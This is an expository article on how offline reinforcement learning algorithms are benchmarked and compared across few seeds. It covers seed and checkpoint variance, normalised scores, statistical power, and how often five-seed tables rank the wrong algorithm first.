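# Comparing offline reinforcement learning algorithms on five seeds: ensembles, seed variance and worst-case percentiles

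## What is being compared when two offline algorithms are compared?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. At each time step, the program observes a state, such as the readings of a turbine, and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward and the next state. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. An episode, or rollout, is one pass through the task from a starting state to the end. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and a good policy has a high average return. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is R = Σ γᵗ rₜ, where t numbers the steps and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

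Most reinforcement learning programs gather their own experience by trying things out. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm must instead learn a policy using only a fixed dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The controller that chose the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy. It may be a human operator, a hand-written rule or an older learned policy, and the algorithm usually does not know which. Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this approach is useful in industrial plants, where sensor readings are logged several times a second and a bad experiment could break equipment or hurt someone. In their problem setting, the practitioner may deploy only one final policy.

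Training goes wrong when the policy starts to choose actions that the data do not cover. Many offline algorithms learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s. The training target for Q(s, a) is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next step, Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the new policy would take, which may differ from the logged one. If the behaviour policy never tried a′ in s′, the estimate is an extrapolation, too high for some actions and too low for others. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates, which are often overestimates, and further training passes these errors back into the values of earlier states. An online learner would try the action, get a poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the action.

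Some algorithms learn a model of how the environment responds and train the policy inside that model. They have another form of the same problem, because the policy can exploit the model's errors in unexplored regions and so perform very well in the model but badly on the real system (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020, *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The usual remedies are to keep the policy near the behaviour policy or to use pessimism, a deliberately low estimate of value where the data give little support. Many methods also use an ensemble, a set of separately trained models, value functions or policies whose outputs the algorithm combines. Disagreement among the members is treated as a sign that the data contain little information about an action.

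### The benchmarks

A finished policy has to be run to find out how good it is. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) uses simulators for this because tests on real systems are hard to standardise. The algorithm trains only on the dataset, typically a million steps, and the researcher then tests the resulting policy in the simulator. The most familiar D4RL tasks involve simulated walking robots named HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. A "random" dataset comes from an untrained policy and a "medium" one from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training to that medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker data. Other tasks involve mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen.

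The original D4RL code is no longer actively maintained. Its successor is Minari, which the Farama Foundation's *Announcing Minari* describes as a standard interface and reference collection for offline datasets. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used 114 Minari datasets, including some they collected themselves. They warn that the Minari versions are not bit-identical to the D4RL ones. Scores on the two versions therefore can't safely be compared, even when the datasets have the same name.

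*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) has 85 datasets across eight types of environment. The policy receives a goal, such as a place in a maze or an arrangement of blocks, and must reach it. Each task has five fixed test goals, and the score is the percentage of successful episodes. Single-task variants fix one goal and attach a reward to it, so standard offline algorithms can use the same data.

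The Industrial Benchmark is older than D4RL. Its designers wanted something closer to plant control than the usual academic tasks, though *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"* (2016) states that it does not approximate any real system. The policy adjusts three controls under a varying external load that it cannot influence. *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017) describes a plant that shows fatigue and consumes resources. Effects are delayed, part of the state is hidden, and noise depends on the state, whereas the walking robots of D4RL have no noise in their transitions.

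In 2020, Swazinna and colleagues generated batches of 100,000 samples for the offline version from three behaviour policies. The "optimized" policy came from an earlier learning method, the "mediocre" one steers to a tolerable fixed point, and the "bad" one steers to a terrible fixed point. They replaced a share ε of the actions with random ones, at ε = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. This gives 16 datasets rather than 18, because at ε = 1 every action is random and the three policies share one dataset.

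Their results suggest how much performance an algorithm can lose by ignoring the offline problem. Returns on this benchmark are negative, and closer to zero is better. DDPG, which was not designed for offline use, had near-worst-case scores of about −960 on all five mediocre datasets with ε below 1, and −178 on the fully random one. MOOSE, the ensemble method the paper introduced, scored between −83 and −64 on the same six datasets. Poor coverage can't fully explain DDPG's low scores, since it did no better with 80% random actions than with none.

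### From a dataset to a table cell

A run is one complete training of one algorithm on one dataset from one seed. The HalfCheetah-medium dataset, for example, was collected once, and every run uses the same copy, so the results carry no information about how an algorithm would perform on a second dataset from the same behaviour policy. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices of training, such as the initial weights of the networks and the order in which the data arrive. Training continues for a set number of updates, which is 500,000 for the value-based methods in the study by Omi and colleagues.

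The policy changes throughout a training run, and a checkpoint is the policy at one moment. The researcher picks one or more checkpoints, plays several test episodes with each in the simulator, and averages the returns to get the run's score. Several episodes are necessary because starting states vary and some environments are noisy. The researcher then changes the seed and trains again from scratch. The number in the table cell is the mean or some other summary of the run scores, usually rescaled.

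Protocols differ a good deal in what they repeat:

| Protocol | Runs per dataset | Checkpoints per run | Test episodes per checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omi and colleagues, seeded runs | 5 | the final one | 100 | normalised return |
| OGBench, tasks without images | 8 | the last 3 | 250 (5 goals × 50) | success rate, mean and SD |
| Swazinna and colleagues (2022) | 5 | the last 10% of those evaluated | 10 | tenth percentile of return |

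In the OGBench row, each run is evaluated on 3 × 250 = 750 episodes, as *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out, so a cell of eight runs covers 6,000 episodes. When algorithms are compared, the unit of replication is the run, so the cell has eight observations of the algorithm rather than 6,000. The 750 episodes within a run all test policies trained from the same initial weights and the same order of data. They measure the quality of that run precisely, but not how much another run would differ. *PathBridger* (2026) accordingly averages the three checkpoints within each seed before taking the mean and standard deviation across seeds.

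In an invented example, five runs score 40, 68, 70, 72 and 75. Their mean is 325/5 = 65, which is lower than four of the five scores. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of a single run from the mean. Here the squared distances add up to 808. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, gives 202, and the square root of that gives an SD of 14.2. The tenth percentile is the score below which 10% of results fall. None of the five runs falls exactly at that position, so software commonly interpolates between the lowest two, which here gives 40 + 0.4 × (68 − 40) = 51.2.

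The same sort of figures show why extra test episodes cannot stand in for extra runs. Let the true quality of runs vary with an SD of 14, and let single episodes of any one policy vary with an SD of 20. With n independent runs and m episodes each, the standard error of the mean (its typical distance from the value that unlimited runs would give) is

SE = √(14²/n + 20²/(n × m)).

Five runs of 100 test episodes each give 6.32, and raising this to 10,000 episodes per run gives 6.26. Ten runs of 50 episodes give 4.52. They use the same total number of test episodes as the first plan but require twice as much training. *Planning as Descent* (2025) sensibly cut the number of test episodes, as OGBench permits, and kept eight independently trained models.

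Comparing two algorithms on a dataset means comparing two distributions of run scores, each sampled only a few times.

Rescaling comes last. Fu and colleagues put the average return of a random policy at 0 and that of an expert at 100:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the two references for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135.0, so a return of 6,000 becomes 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18 = 50.6. This rescaling cannot change which algorithm leads on a single dataset, but it does change how much each dataset counts in an average over many.

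The meaning of "expert" also varies. In D4RL it means a policy trained online for the walking robots, the data-collecting controller for one family of mazes, and an estimate of the best possible score for another. Omi and colleagues instead define the expert level as the dataset's average return and give it a score of 1. If the episodes in a HalfCheetah dataset had an average return of 5,000, the policy that scores 50.6 on D4RL's scale would score 1.19 on theirs, which is above the expert level. OGBench success rates need no rescaling, and the Industrial Benchmark figures above are plain returns.

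### Which checkpoint gets deployed?

Offline reinforcement learning has no reliable equivalent of early stopping, the routine way to choose a checkpoint in supervised learning. In supervised learning, the researcher holds back some labelled examples as a validation set and stops training when the error on them starts to rise. In offline reinforcement learning, held-back transitions record only what followed the behaviour policy's actions, so they do not show what would happen when a new policy acts differently. The learned value function is also an unreliable measure of the new policy, because training has pushed the policy towards actions that the function overrates.

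Swazinna and colleagues concluded in 2020 that they could not hope to do much better than random when selecting policies. According to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), standard offline algorithms often make no selection and just output the final policy after a fixed number of updates, without validation.

The final policy is not necessarily a good one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that performance rises and falls during training, and that common rules for picking a policy can choose one much worse than the best one reached. They studied online learning, where the policy keeps changing the data it learns from, so the size of the effect may differ offline. But one cause they list, that value functions learn from targets that are themselves estimates, also applies offline.

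Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a policy's return from another policy's data. In 2020, Fu and colleagues thought it was not yet reliable enough. They cited an advertising contest with a huge dataset, where the estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Bozkurt (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, still considers it risky to deploy a policy on such estimates alone. The approach is also circular, because the estimator has its own settings, and *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) points out that choosing them without the true values is a separate selection problem.

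Still, it sometimes works. In a study of bus holding (deciding how long buses should wait at stops), *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), the value function's average estimate at the end of training cleanly separated high-return from low-return policies. The robot navigation project *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) chooses its checkpoint by fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a fresh value function for each saved policy. Omi and colleagues credit an earlier study with showing that this technique can often rank policies. Ruling out bad policies is very useful in practice, but it doesn't rank the remaining ones, and success with buses is weak evidence that a method will work on a turbine. By default, the choice of which checkpoint to deploy seems close to arbitrary, and a practitioner who believes otherwise would need evidence from their own application. Swazinna and colleagues accounted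 for this in their 2022 test by pooling policies from the last tenth of training, as if the practitioner had stopped at a random moment, and reporting a low percentile.

Many published scores depend on tuning that the practitioner could not have done. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) distinguish "zero-shot" offline learning, where one trains a single policy and deploys it as it is, from training several policies, testing them in the target environment and deploying the best. They argue that many papers implicitly do the second, because researchers tune hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) by running policies in the simulator. D4RL had set aside separate tasks for tuning to prevent this.

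Even direct tests of policies can mislead when there are few of them. Jackson and colleagues found a cluster of policies, produced by the algorithm ReBRAC on Hopper-medium, that had lower average returns than the others but higher returns in their best episodes. Someone choosing after one episode from each policy could easily prefer them. Two algorithms in the same table may therefore differ in how much testing went into choosing their settings, and the table seldom includes that amount.

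## Why do runs of the same algorithm differ?

Runs of one algorithm on one dataset start from different weights and see the data in a different order, because their seeds differ. Each update uses a minibatch, a small random sample of transitions (256 is a common size), and many algorithms also add random noise during training. Scores also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the seed, and a five-seed table deals with the various sources in different ways:

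| Source of variation | In a typical five-seed table |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | differ between runs |
| Minibatch order and training noise | differ between runs |
| Checkpoint at which training stops | same number of updates in every run; one checkpoint or an average of several |
| Test episodes | differ, but each run's score averages over them |
| Draw of the dataset | fixed: every run uses the same copy |
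| Hyperparameters | fixed, usually after some tuning |

The spread among five scores therefore contains no information about the last two rows. An engineer who logs new data from the same plant, or who has to choose the settings without a simulator, should expect more variation than the table shows, but can't tell from the table how much more.

### How a small difference grows

TD3+BC is a simple offline algorithm in which the growth is easy to follow. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made it by adding an imitation term to an online algorithm called TD3 and rescaling the states. TD3 trains two value networks, Q₁ and Q₂. For a recorded transition from s to s′ with reward r, both networks learn to match the target

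y = r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where a′ is again the policy's own choice in s′. The algorithm then adjusts the policy, written π, to maximise, on average over the dataset,

λ × Q₁(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. The first part favours actions with high estimated values. The second part penalises distance from the recorded action, and λ sets the balance between them. TD3 takes the smaller of two estimates in order to counter overestimation. But the policy climbs Q₁ alone, as the equations in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) make explicit, so it can still exploit that network's errors.

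Suppose that two actions in some state have true returns of 50 and 20, but the dataset includes neither action in that state. The estimated returns then depend on how each network happens to extrapolate. Run A estimates 52 and 51, and run B estimates 51 and 52. The estimates for each action differ by only one point, but run A's policy moves towards the first action and run B's towards the second, which is 30 points worse.

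The value estimates then feed on themselves. Run B's target for the preceding state includes an estimate of 52 for an action worth 20, so with γ = 0.99 that target is almost 32 points too high. A later update passes the error to the state before that, and so on back along the recorded path. Errors can also pile up where the same kinds of state keep coming round, as they do for a walking robot. If every round of updates adds a fresh overestimate b to the discounted old error, then

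new error = b + γ × old error,

which settles at b/(1 − γ), or 100b when γ = 0.99. Two runs whose fresh errors are 0.1 and 0.2 end up 10 and 20 points too high. An error of the same size for every action would do no harm, since the ranking of the actions would stay the same, but real errors differ between actions.

Nothing in a fixed dataset corrects run B. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied policies that continued to learn online after offline training. A cautious variant of TD3 was more stable than the original, but on one task with a four-legged robot its performance could still collapse if the store of experience started out full of the offline data. The paper attributes the collapse to a lack of prompt online feedback. The algorithm sampled old and new transitions uniformly, so for a while it was still learning from something close to a fixed dataset.

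The imitation term in TD3+BC keeps the policies from two runs close to the recorded actions, which limits how much the policies can differ, but the runs' value estimates can still differ.

### The score as a sum

The sources of variation are easier to compare if the score is a sum:

score = algorithm + dataset + seed + checkpoint + test noise.

The algorithm term is the average score over all the other sources of variation. The other terms are deviations from that average due to the particular dataset, training run, stopping point and test episodes. Their variances are σ_D², σ_S², σ_C² and σ_T², respectively, and σ_S² is the seed variance. If the deviations are independent, their variances add. If the hyperparameters are fixed, their effect is part of the algorithm term; otherwise they need their own term.

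For the mean of n runs on one dataset, with k checkpoints per run and m test episodes per checkpoint,

variance of the mean = σ_D² + σ_S²/n + σ_C²/(n × k) + σ_T²/(n × k × m).

More test episodes shrink only the last term, and more checkpoints shrink only the last two. More runs shrink the seed term. The dataset term shrinks only if the researcher collects more datasets.

The invented example in the previous section gave the true quality of runs an SD of 14, which is a variance of 196. Let 144 of that come from the seed and 52 from the checkpoint, and keep the variance of 400 for single episodes. Leaving the dataset term aside, some possible plans compare as follows:

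| Plan | Seed term | Checkpoint term | Test term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 1 checkpoint, 100 episodes | 28.8 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 6.32 |
| 5 runs, 1 checkpoint, 10,000 episodes | 28.8 | 10.4 | 0.008 | 6.26 |
| 5 runs, 10 checkpoints, 100 episodes each | 28.8 | 1.04 | 0.08 | 5.47 |
| 10 runs, 1 checkpoint, 50 episodes | 14.4 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 4.52 |

Even with unlimited checkpoints and unlimited testing of each, the mean of five runs would have a standard error of √28.8 = 5.37. The figure for ten checkpoints is also optimistic, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and so provide less information than independent ones.

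When two algorithms train on the same dataset, any difficulty that affects both equally cancels out of the difference between their scores. The difference still depends on how much better the dataset suits one algorithm than the other, and running more seeds can't reduce that effect.

### Data, seed and test noise in practice

Few experiments vary the data and the seed together. Shihab, Akter and colleagues (2026) did so in *CODS*, while testing a method that selects 10% of an offline dataset to reuse in later training runs. The method starts from a random 2% of the transitions and repeatedly adds those that the value function currently predicts worst, so different selection seeds produce different subsets. Two subsets for the same task had only 36% to 47% of their combined transitions in common.

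The experiment covered four combinations of dataset and algorithm: TD3+BC on Walker2d-medium, IQL on Hopper-medium, and CQL on both HalfCheetah-medium and a maze task. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, and IQL learns values without evaluating such actions. For each combination, the researchers made five subsets and trained three policies on each, for 15 runs per combination. They attribute 71% of the variance to the dataset and configuration, 17% to the selection seed and 12% to the downstream (ordinary training) seed.

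The 71% is hard to use. The four combinations differ in both dataset and algorithm, so that share can't be divided between the two. They are also different tasks with different typical scores, not repeated draws from one behaviour policy. It is unclear which quantity's variance the percentages describe. The combinations' mean scores are 78.5, 65.1, 43.1 and 58.0, which have a variance of about 217, while the variance within a combination averages about 5. The combinations would therefore account for about 98% of the variance in raw scores. The paper's statistical model uses differences between CODS and a rival method, and a rough calculation from CODS's lead over one rival, ReDOR, gives about 65%. The published shares probably describe such differences.

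Within a combination, changing the subset contributed somewhat more variance (17 on the paper's percentage scale) than changing the training seed (12). On that scale, the mean of the 15 nested runs has a variance of 17/5 + 12/15 = 4.2. Fifteen runs on a single subset would take as much compute to train, but their mean would have a variance of 17 + 12/15 = 17.8, and the spread among them would reflect only the training-seed variance of 12.

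It is uncertain how far this carries over to full datasets, because the subsets are small, they all come from one parent dataset, and the selection rule depends on a learned value function. A new full-sized dataset from the same behaviour policy could matter more or less than a new subset. The 12% also includes any checkpoint and test noise left after Shihab and colleagues averaged the last ten checkpoints, with ten episodes at each.

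On physical robots, it is hard to run many test episodes, and test noise can be larger than any effect of the seed. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost robot arm, and tested each one on the same ten arrangements of balls. These were imitation policies, which copy recorded actions and have no value function, so the feedback described above could not occur. In 12 cases Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice. The two counts differed by 2.0 successes out of 10 on average, compared with about 1.8 for two sets of ten fair coin tosses. The outcome changed in 40 of the 120 pairs of attempts, where 44 changes would be expected if every attempt had been an independent draw.

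Cowling then asked whether different seeds differed by more than this. They mostly did not for ACT, a policy trained from scratch with four seeds for each amount of data. For SmolVLA, a pretrained model, the four seeds scored 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10 after training on 200 demonstrations. Most of the gap came from attempts in which the arm never started moving, which numbered 8, 7, 4 and 0 respectively. The demonstrations opened with a few idle seconds, and some runs had apparently learned to stay still. Every SmolVLA run began from the same pretrained weights, so minibatch order and training noise were enough to cause this gap.

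A third policy, Diffusion Policy, was the least repeatable. With 100 demonstrations, one seed scored 6 out of 10 and another scored 0 on two separate tests. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed scored 3 and the second 7, but the second seed's model scored only 2 when Cowling retested it six days later. Cowling estimates that testing four seeds with ten attempts each can detect a seed effect only when it is as large as 3 successes against 9, so ACT may well have a modest seed effect that the experiment missed.

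### Late checkpoints

Fujimoto and Gu measured how far the worst of the last ten evaluations fell short in each run on D4RL's walking robots. All the offline algorithms they tried, including their own, had large drops near the end of training, while TD3 trained online did not. A run's score may therefore depend on exactly when training stopped. The final offline policies also varied more between test episodes than the online ones, and an offline policy with a reasonable average could still do badly in some episodes.

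Random actions can't explain the drops, because TD3+BC's policy always takes the same action in the same state. Fujimoto and Gu hypothesise that a policy that has never run in the environment reaches states the data do not cover and generalises poorly there. That seems plausible, but they did not test it. They used ten episodes per evaluation, so some of the bad evaluations were probably due to chance.

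That kind of luck is a much weaker explanation for the online results in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates* (Tessler, Merlis and Mannor, 2019). They tested the policy on 100 episodes every 1,000 training steps and plotted the five seeds separately, without smoothing. TD3 reached about 3,500 on Hopper and the maximum of 1,000 on a pole-balancing task, but a near-optimal policy could become very bad by the next checkpoint. Their explanation is that a small change in a neural network's weights can change its output a great deal.

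This is hard to reconcile with the steady online TD3 that Fujimoto and Gu reported. At the least, it means that a fixed dataset can't be the only cause of swings between checkpoints. But the offline setting does remove the remedy of going back to an earlier checkpoint or training until the returns recover.

Averaging scores over late checkpoints, as in the CODS experiments, makes the reported results less variable. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms' average performance, but a practitioner who deploys one checkpoint still faces the full variance between checkpoints.

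### Why are some tasks stable?

Seeds do not always matter much. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tested four offline goal-reaching algorithms on four OGBench datasets, running five seeds for each of 64 combinations of two hyperparameters. They describe the seed variance as small. Averaged over the 64 combinations, it was between 0.0012 and 0.0056, depending on the algorithm and dataset, with success measured from 0 to 1.

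The square roots of those variances are 0.035 and 0.075, so runs with the same settings typically differed from their mean by about 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Many published leads of one algorithm over another are smaller than that. But much of this spread could be test noise. Each run seems to have had 50 test episodes, ten for each of five goals. At a success rate of 60%, chance alone would give a variance of 0.6 × 0.4/50 = 0.0048 over 50 independent episodes, so differences in training may have added very little.

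The study's design reduced the variation between seeds. Training had four phases, and at the start of each later phase all runs restarted from one shared checkpoint, taken from the settings that had done best so far. In the last phase, the five seeds therefore differed in their minibatches and in the goals they sampled for training, but they shared the same initial weights and the same first three quarters of training. This measurement could not detect whether runs would have diverged early, as runs A and B did in the example above. The study is better evidence about hyperparameters. On the medium-sized ant maze, GCIQL averaged 34% success over the 64 combinations and reached 70% with the best one, a gap far larger than the seed SD. The 160,000-run study by Omi and colleagues compares the effects of settings and seeds on a much larger scale.

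*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) reports even less variation on a real robot arm. The team retrained selected policies with two further seeds, this time from scratch. The scores of about 90% of the retrained policies changed by less than 2%, and the largest change was 6%. But the team mainly retrained the best and second-best policies for each task, so unstable policies were less likely to be included.

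The agreement is also closer than their test noise would suggest. One of their policies, trained with IQL to lift a lid, averaged 0.880 over 12 attempts with an SD of 0.149. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that mean would be 0.149/√12 = 0.043, or about 5% of the score. Perhaps the tests had similar starting positions, which would make the means agree more closely than the SD implies.

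Part of the stability in these two studies probably comes from how the algorithms obtain a policy. All four algorithms in the goal-reaching study use advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated values. IQL works similarly. Because the policy is trained only on recorded actions, a chance overestimate of an untried action's value has little influence on it. Zhou and colleagues' data also came mostly from successful scripted behaviour, and a policy that stays close to good data is less likely to perform badly.

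The task matters too. When Shihab and colleagues trained ten seeds on nearly the whole dataset, the SD of TD3+BC was 0.8 on HalfCheetah-medium, 1.5 on Walker2d-medium and 1.8 on Hopper-medium. HalfCheetah can stumble and carry on, whereas an episode with either of the other two robots ends when it falls, so a slightly wrong action can cost the rest of the return. In the maze task the SDs were larger, 2.7 for IQL and 3.5 for CQL. There the reward comes only at the goal, and value estimates have to pass back through a long chain of states to reach the start. (All of these SDs come after averaging ten checkpoints, so a practitioner with a single checkpoint would probably see more.)

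A low spread can also mean that scores are close to the maximum or minimum. In Cowling's experiment, three of ACT's four seeds succeeded in all ten attempts with 100 demonstrations, while with 12 demonstrations the four seeds together succeeded once in 40 attempts. Seeds can differ most when scores fall between these extremes, especially where training can settle on either of two behaviours, such as reaching for the ball or staying still.

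Runs seem to vary more when there is less data. On Walker2d-medium, TD3+BC's standard deviation rose from 1.5 on nearly all the data to 3.6 on random 10% subsets. The second figure includes differences between the subsets as well as between seeds, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from training.

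## How often do five seeds rank the wrong algorithm first?

Published tables usually rank algorithms by mean score and print the highest in bold. When each mean comes from five seeds, the worse algorithm can rank first by chance. How often this happens depends on how much scores vary from seed to seed and on the true gap between the algorithms, meaning the difference in mean score over unlimited seeds on the same dataset.

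Let two algorithms have the same seed SD, σ, and a true gap of δ. With n independent runs each, both means have a variance of σ²/n. The variances add, so the difference between the means has a variance of 2σ²/n and an SD of σ√(2/n). If that difference follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on δ, the worse algorithm comes first whenever the difference falls below zero:

chance of a wrong order = Φ(−δ / (σ√(2/n))),

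where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. For five runs, √(2/5) = 0.632. A true gap of half an SD then gives Φ(−0.5/0.632) = Φ(−0.79), or 21%, and a gap of one SD gives Φ(−1.58), or 6%.

| True gap | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 38% | 35% | 29% | 21% |
| 0.5σ | 27% | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| σ | 11% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
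| 2σ | 0.7% | 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

If the gap between two algorithms is half as large, ranking them equally reliably takes four times as many runs, because the error rate depends on the gap times the square root of the number of runs. Twenty runs with a gap of a quarter of an SD rank the wrong algorithm first as often as five runs with a gap of half an SD.

A lead of the same number of points is more reliable on some tasks than on others. In the runs by Shihab and colleagues, the SD was 0.8 on HalfCheetah-medium, 1.8 on Hopper-medium and 3.5 for CQL in the maze. If a rival algorithm varied by the same amount and were truly 2 points better, it would almost never rank lower after five runs each on HalfCheetah, but it would 4% of the time on Hopper and 18% of the time in the maze.

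Nobody knows δ in advance, so using the formula to estimate roughly how many published rankings are wrong requires an assumption about how large the true gaps usually are. If the gaps across many comparisons are normally distributed around zero with an SD of τ, the share of wrong five-run rankings is arctan(0.632σ/τ)/π, with the angle in radians. That share is 29% when τ is half of σ, 18% when they are equal and 10% when τ is twice σ. It is presumably closer to 29% for comparisons between small variations on one method.

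### Power

Even two identical algorithms will produce a ranking, since one of the means has to be higher. A significance test checks whether the observed gap is larger than chance would usually produce between equal algorithms. At the standard 5% level, one in 20 comparisons of equal algorithms should produce a false positive, where the test wrongly finds a difference. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

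The standard choice is the t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the spread of the runs. With five runs each, the observed gap must exceed about 1.46 times the estimated SD to pass. An algorithm that is truly one SD better therefore usually fails the test unless chance widens the observed gap or lowers the estimated SD, so comparisons that pass tend to overstate the gap.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) simulated 10,000 comparisons for each combination of gap and number of runs. The first two columns of percentages below are the paper's t-test results for normally distributed scores. The last column comes from a power calculation.

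| True gap | Power, 5 runs each | Power, 10 runs each | Runs each for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 11% | 18% | 64 |
| σ | 28% | 56% | 17 |
| 2σ | 79% | 99% | 6 |

For 80% power at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. For a gap of one SD this gives 16 runs each, and allowing for the fact that σ is itself an estimate brings it to 17.

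When the true gap is one SD, five runs of each algorithm rank the better one first 94% of the time but give a significant result less than a third of the time. The ranking is correct whenever the measured difference has the right sign, but a significant result also requires a difference large enough to rule out a gap of zero. A reader who sees only the ranking can't tell whether the true gap is one SD, in which case the order is probably right, or close to zero, in which case it is nearly a coin toss.

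Calculating the required number of runs from a small pilot study is risky, because five runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation (SD). In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer work through a case with a true gap of 0.9 SD. Their calculation gives 17 runs per algorithm if the researcher knows the SD. If the pilot underestimates the SD by 40%, which is not unusual with five runs, the calculation gives only 7.

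### Early warnings

The same paper describes an experiment from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), in which Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. All the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

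Two five-run means of the same algorithm differ by 0.5σ on average by chance alone. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will show a large difference. The experiment therefore shows that a false difference can arise, but it does not measure how often.

Colas and colleagues gave a second demonstration in 2018. They compared two groups of five HalfCheetah runs, both from the same implementation of DDPG, as if they came from different algorithms. The difference was significant by the usual standard, with p = 0.031, meaning that equal algorithms would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. To estimate how often such false positives occur, they took 42 runs of DDPG and repeatedly drew two groups at random. With five runs per group, the version of the t-test that allows unequal variances gave false positives a little more than 5% of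 the time. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs, did so about 10% of the time.

The opposite error also occurred. One version of DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions and another by adding noise to its network's weights. With five runs each, their means were 3,523 and 4,905, and the difference was not significant (t-test, p = 0.1). With ten runs each, the means were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037. The five-run ranking was right, but five runs were too few to confirm it. The five-run gap was about 1.2 SDs, and for a gap of that size the formula gives only a 3% chance of a wrong order.

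In their 2019 paper, Colas and colleagues trained TD3 and another online algorithm, SAC, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC's mean was better by 0.93 SD. If that is the true gap, five runs each would put TD3 first about 7% of the time. They report that tests of the means need 10 to 15 runs per algorithm to detect this gap with 80% power. The normal formula gives about 19, and the difference may be due to the shape of the real score distributions. They also write that five runs would be enough only if the gap were three to four times as large. This seems too pessimistic, because in their own simulations five runs detect a gap of two SDs, just over twice as large, 79% of the time.

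These studies used online algorithms, and offline runs may have larger or smaller SDs. But the chance of a wrong order depends only on the ratio of the gap to the SD, so the calculations also apply to offline runs once that ratio is known.

### Picking the best of many

A results table rarely contains just two algorithms. Suppose it has nine equally good ones, each run on five seeds. If single runs have an SD of σ, the five-seed means still differ by luck, with an SD of σ/√5 = 0.447σ. The largest of nine independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.485 SDs above the centre, so the best mean is expected to be 1.485 × 0.447σ = 0.66σ above the true mean. If σ is 5 points, the winner looks 3.3 points better than it is, on average.

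Testing every pair of methods does not solve the problem. Nine methods make 36 pairs, and if all nine performed equally well, an average of 1.8 pairs would still be falsely significant at the 5% level. Colas and colleagues describe a common correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This controls false positives but reduces the power to detect real differences, which is already low with five runs.

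Comparing more methods also makes it harder for the best one to rank first. A method that is half an SD better than a single rival has the higher five-run mean 79% of the time. If it is half an SD better than each of eight rivals, it ranks first only 40% of the time, because it must beat the highest of their eight means. For a method that is one SD better, the figure falls from 94% to 76%.

On average, the winner's score falls when someone repeats the experiment with new seeds. A method comes first partly because it is good and partly because its seeds were lucky, and new seeds are, on average, neither lucky nor unlucky. With nine equally good methods, the expected fall is the full 0.66σ.

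If the methods do differ, part of the lead is real. Let their true means vary around the group's average with an SD of τ. The share of the winner's observed lead over that average that should survive replication is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

With τ = 0.5σ and five runs per method, the expected share of a method's lead over the average that remains in new runs is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.2) = 56%. The best of nine methods would appear about 1.0σ above the average but would be only about 0.55σ above it in new runs. With 20 runs per method, 83% of the lead would remain.

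A later paper that reruns the winner as a baseline will therefore tend to report a lower score for it, even with identical code and settings. Selection alone is enough to cause this drop, though a careless reimplementation is sometimes to blame.

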